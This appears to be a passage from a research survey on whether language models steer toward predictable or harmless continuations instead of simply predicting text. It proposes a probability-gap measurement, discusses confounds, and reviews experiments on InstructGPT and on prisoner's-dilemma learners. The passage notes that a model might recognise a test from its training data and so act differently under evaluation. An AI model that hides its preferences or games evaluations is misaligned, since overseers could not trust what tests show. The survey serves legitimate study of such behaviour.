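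As described, the test would catch only an enormous bias. If the most common word after "this" has a probability of 10%, the model would have to overrate "~!@" about a thousandfold before greedy decoding picked it. A model that doubled the probability of "~!@" from 0.01% to 0.02% would pass. Training would do little to correct that error, because it adds only about 0.00004 bits to the average surprisal each time "this" occurs. Rare tokens are therefore a good place to look for a weak preference, but the test should measure their probabilities instead of checking which word the model writes.

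One occurrence is also too few to establish a token's true frequency. For a rare token, the relative uncertainty after k occurrences is about 1/√k, which is about 10% after 100 occurrences and 1% after 10,000. Murphy and Megan add that finding suitable tokens would require analysing an enormous training set.

Researchers could avoid both problems by planting two equally common marker tokens in the training text. One would always introduce the same 50-word passage, and the other would introduce 50 words drawn at random each time. The fixed passage should not repeat itself, so that the test measures a preference for predictability rather than repetition.

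### A possible measurement

Nobody appears to have published the following measurement, but existing methods supply most of its parts. For each token v that could come next in a given context, calculate

gap(v) = log₂ q(v) − log₂ p(v)

where q(v) is the model's probability for the token and p(v) is its true frequency in that context. A gap of 1 means that the model gives the token twice the probability it should. Then add the token to the context and calculate H(v), the entropy of the text that follows. Across many tokens, fit the line

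gap(v) = a + b × H(v)

For a well-calibrated predictor, b is zero. For a steering model, b is negative, because the model overrates tokens that lead to predictable text.

To estimate H(v), Cao and colleagues sample many continuations after the token and average their total surprisal. Looking only one or a few tokens ahead takes less compute.

The true frequency is harder to get, because most contexts in ordinary English occur only once. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, solved this by creating a language with known probabilities. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, so the model gives the exact probability of any text in that language. They then trained new models on a million of its sentences and calculated the gap between the new models'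 probabilities and the true ones for whole sentences. The same method would work for single tokens.

Suppose four tokens can come next. A steering model multiplies each true frequency by 2^(−H/2) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table compares the steering model with an accurate model sampled at temperature 0.5.

| Token | True frequency | Entropy of the following token (bits) | Steering model | Gap | Temperature 0.5 | Gap |
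|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 40% | 4 | 23.5% | −0.77 | 47.1% | +0.23 |
| X | 40% | 2 | 47.1% | +0.23 | 47.1% | +0.23 |
| Y | 10% | 4 | 5.9% | −0.77 | 2.9% | −1.77 |
| Z | 10% | 0 | 23.5% | +1.23 | 2.9% | −1.77 |

In the steering model, each extra bit of entropy lowers the gap by 0.5, so b = −0.5. Steering makes the model's prediction at the current step 0.17 bits less accurate, but it lowers the average entropy of the following token in the model's own output from 2.8 bits to 2.1.

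The low temperature also distorts the probabilities, but the distortion depends only on how common each token is. W and X have the same gap, and so do Y and Z, even though different text follows them. The test should therefore compare tokens with the same true frequency. Otherwise, a model that gives rare tokens too little probability could seem to prefer or avoid predictable text, depending on what usually follows rare tokens.

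### Learning errors can look like steering

The main confound is that ordinary learning errors may also favour easy continuations. A model might learn a stock phrase, such as the opening of a copyright notice, before it learns the many rarer ways a sentence could continue. It would then overestimate the probability of the phrase's first word, which happens to lead to predictable text. Pipis and colleagues saw a related error in their puzzles, where small networks gave too much probability to the step that was easiest to learn.

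LeBrun and colleagues found that their models systematically underestimated the probability of new sentences from the artificial language, with larger errors for rarer sentences. After about five passes through the training set, the error disappeared for the sentences in that set but not for new ones.

The models also overestimated sentences that the researchers had deliberately garbled. Text after a garbled word is probably hard to predict, so this error would push b upward and could cancel out a weak preference for predictable text, leaving b at zero.

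Collecting more training data would help only partly. LeBrun and colleagues found that it reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. Cao and colleagues explain why some errors are so persistent, using a simplified model that derails after producing a token it saw only once in training. With m training tokens, the chance of producing such a token is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

where α measures how quickly word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. For code, α is about 1.5, so a thousand times as much data makes these tokens ten times rarer. For prose, α is close to 1, and more data hardly helps. A bias that survives a large increase in data could therefore still be a learning error.

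Swapping the two planted markers would be a better control. Researchers could train one model on text in which marker Y introduces random words and marker Z introduces the fixed passage, and another on text with the roles reversed. If the extra probability goes to whichever marker introduces the fixed passage, the marker itself can't be the cause. This still doesn't prove that the model steers toward predictable text, because a predictable passage might affect how well the network learns the marker before it.

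The measurement also needs a sensitivity check on a model trained with a reward for low entropy, which should have a clearly negative b. If it doesn't, the method is probably too insensitive to support conclusions about ordinary models. One forum commenter suggests training a model with feedback except when a special token appears in the context. If the feedback rewarded low entropy, researchers could compare the same model's choices with and without that token.

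Some of the contexts should be text that the tested model wrote, because training on human text would not remove a preference that operates only when the model continues its own text. An artificial language is useful here too, because the model used to generate the language assigns a true probability to every continuation of any context, however strange.

### The closest existing measurement

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, came close to measuring steering while trying to solve a different problem, which was that their models' text became less predictable as it got longer. To correct this, they calculated how uncertain the model would be after each possible next word in a human-written context. They then adjusted the word probabilities until the model's average uncertainty was the same after its own choices as after the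 human writers' choices.

This comparison doesn't require true frequencies, because the human text is a sample of what people write. In the four-token example, the average would be 2.8 bits after the human choices and 2.1 bits after the steering model's choices.

Braverman and colleagues tried the correction on an LSTM, an older type of network than the transformer. The perplexity of its long generated passages had risen to about 93, compared with 58 on human text, and the correction lowered it by almost 20 points. They don't report the size of the adjustment, but the drop suggests that the adjustment took probability away from words followed by uncertain text. If so, the uncorrected model was biased toward those words, which is the opposite of steering.

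Steering makes predictions of human text worse, but penalising uncertainty can improve them because it offsets an existing error. An accurate model would predict best without any such correction.

This is some evidence against steering in one small model from 2019, but it can't rule out a weak preference for predictable text, because the average mixes several kinds of error. In the four-token example, lowering the temperature raises the average from 2.8 to 2.9 bits even though no token's probability depends on what follows it.

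### The Steering Behaviour experiments

The experiments that Murphy and Megan ran tested whether a model avoids offensive text, not whether it prefers predictable text. Their prompts asked a model to choose at random between two answers. Answer A might be an obscene message claiming that the moon landing was fake, and answer B "Hi, I am here to help". They measured only the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B" as the next token. They reasoned that, since the letters are harmless, a model that avoided "A" must be anticipating the text after it.

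They tested four sizes of GPT-3 and the corresponding InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used 1,088 test prompts, and 1,122 control prompts in which both answers were offensive or both were harmless. The base models showed almost no preference on average. All the InstructGPT models except the second-largest, text-curie-001, clearly favoured the harmless answer. On the control prompts, all four InstructGPT models were close to neutral.

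The researchers built the prompts from about 32 pairs of answers and 25 templates, so the sample is less varied than it looks. They advise readers to treat the error bars as too narrow.

Murphy and Megan expected fine-tuning to encourage looking ahead because they believed it scored complete responses. But OpenAI had trained most of these models to imitate human demonstrations and the models' own highest-rated responses. Any pressure to look ahead would have had to come from how people selected those responses.

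The researchers also found a simpler explanation for their result. The offensive sentence was already in the prompt, next to the letter "A", so a model could have learned to give low probability to anything associated with offensive text, without anticipating that it would have to write the sentence.

They therefore planned a second experiment with two kinds of prompt. In one, the letter alone would be a complete answer. In the other, the model would have to repeat the whole sentence, for example because the prompt described a coin toss that decided which sentence to say. A model that looked ahead should avoid the offensive option more strongly when it would have to write that sentence out. They don't appear to have published results from this experiment.

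### Is the model imitating a character?

A commenter on the post objected that even this result wouldn't show steering. Suppose the prompt introduces a conversation with an AI assistant that never says anything offensive. An accurate predictor should avoid "A", because an offensive reply would contradict the description. Fine-tuning could build the same description into the weights, so that the model avoids "A" even without the prompt. In both cases, the model would be accurately predicting what a polite character says.

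Murphy replied that the source of the bias matters. He thinks the bias probably comes from looking ahead if no prompt asks for politeness and training has scored whole responses. But a polite character would also have more reason to avoid "A" when it had to say the whole sentence, so the planned experiment would not settle the disagreement.

The objection also applies to predictable text, because a model that continues a repetitive context may just be predicting a repetitive source. The gap measurement accounts for this in base models, because the true frequency includes every kind of source. If 5% of writers would start a chant at a given point in a text, a model that gives the chant a 5% probability has a gap of zero, and only a higher probability could count as steering.

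Testing for this preference is harder in chat models because they aren't supposed to match the frequencies of any body of text. Researchers could compare a chat model with its base model, but a difference might just reflect the style of the fine-tuning data.

### A prisoner's dilemma for learning systems

Besides the number-guessing test described earlier, Krueger and colleagues designed another test for whether a system gives up something now for a later benefit. A program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current round but takes a full point from the next, so a program that always defects averages −0.5 points per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained programs to maximise only the current reward, so a program passes if it defects.

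As in the number-guessing test, programs passed under simple training, but many failed when the researchers added population-based training, especially if it often replaced the weakest programs. To prevent this, the researchers moved programs between copies of the game, so that one program's cooperation benefited another. This made failures much rarer, but cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with only ten programs and replacement after every round.

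Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move, also failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. It had no population of competitors and gave no weight to future rewards. But because it usually repeated its last move, its estimates came mostly from cooperating after cooperating, which earned 0, and defecting after defecting, which earned −0.5, so they no longer clearly favored defecting. A system can behave as though it values a later benefit when it has only learned a misleading average.

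A 2023 proposal describes two ways to test language models with this game, but it reports no results. Researchers could explain the goal in a prompt, though the answer might depend heavily on the wording. They could instead fine-tune the model in the game, rewarding it only for the current round. Cooperation after such training would be more worrying. However, a model trained on human text might cooperate because people in that text do, or it might recognise the test because Krueger and colleagues' paper was in its training data.

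In the discussion of the proposal, one participant called imitation a central obstacle to testing language models this way. Another suggested running the test in a carefully invented language, far enough from ordinary text that the model couldn't simply imitate human players. Researchers could also check whether many different prompts produce the same behaviour, since a single imitated character is unlikely to fit them all.

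### Newer experiments

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test directly whether models steer toward predictable text, but some address related problems. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies usually told models how to act, so the results might reflect obedience rather than preference. The paper instead tests whether the preferences that five leading models state about various entities predict their later behavior. A test for a preference for predictable text should likewise avoid asking the model to produce it.

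Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny models on simple stories, with and without the training signal from later tokens. The average loss was 2.53 with the signal and 3.29 without it. But this comparison measures how well the models prepare for later text, not whether they steer what that text will be.

### What would count as a positive result

A convincing result would include a negative b among tokens that are equally common in the same context. The effect should appear in the next-token probabilities, before any decoding rule applies, and should move with the predictable passage when researchers swap the markers. It should also extend to predictable passages that don't repeat themselves, such as a count or a fixed speech, because otherwise a bias toward repetition would be a simpler explanation.

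Looking inside the model could provide stronger evidence. Researchers would first need to find an internal estimate of how predictable the text after a token will be. They could then alter that estimate while leaving the context unchanged. If raising the estimated predictability made the token more probable, and training errors could not explain the link, the model would be steering toward predictable text in the full sense.

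A forum commenter has proposed another internal sign. A model that only predicts text should start solving any puzzle it reads, in case the solution comes next, but a model that controls the text could skip that work by never giving the solution. Researchers might therefore compare how much a model works on a puzzle when it will write the continuation with how much it works when someone else will. Less work in its own text would suggest that the model expects to control what follows, although the difference could have other causes.

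A loop alone, however long, is never enough to establish that a model prefers predictable text. It shows which tokens the decoder picked, but not how often those tokens should have occurred or how predictable the alternatives would have been. A model can also loop when its predictions are almost perfectly accurate. In the earlier Bayes example, the correct probability of another copy was 98.9% after three repetitions. A model that gave it 99% would have a gap of only about 0.001 bits and would still loop under greedy decoding.
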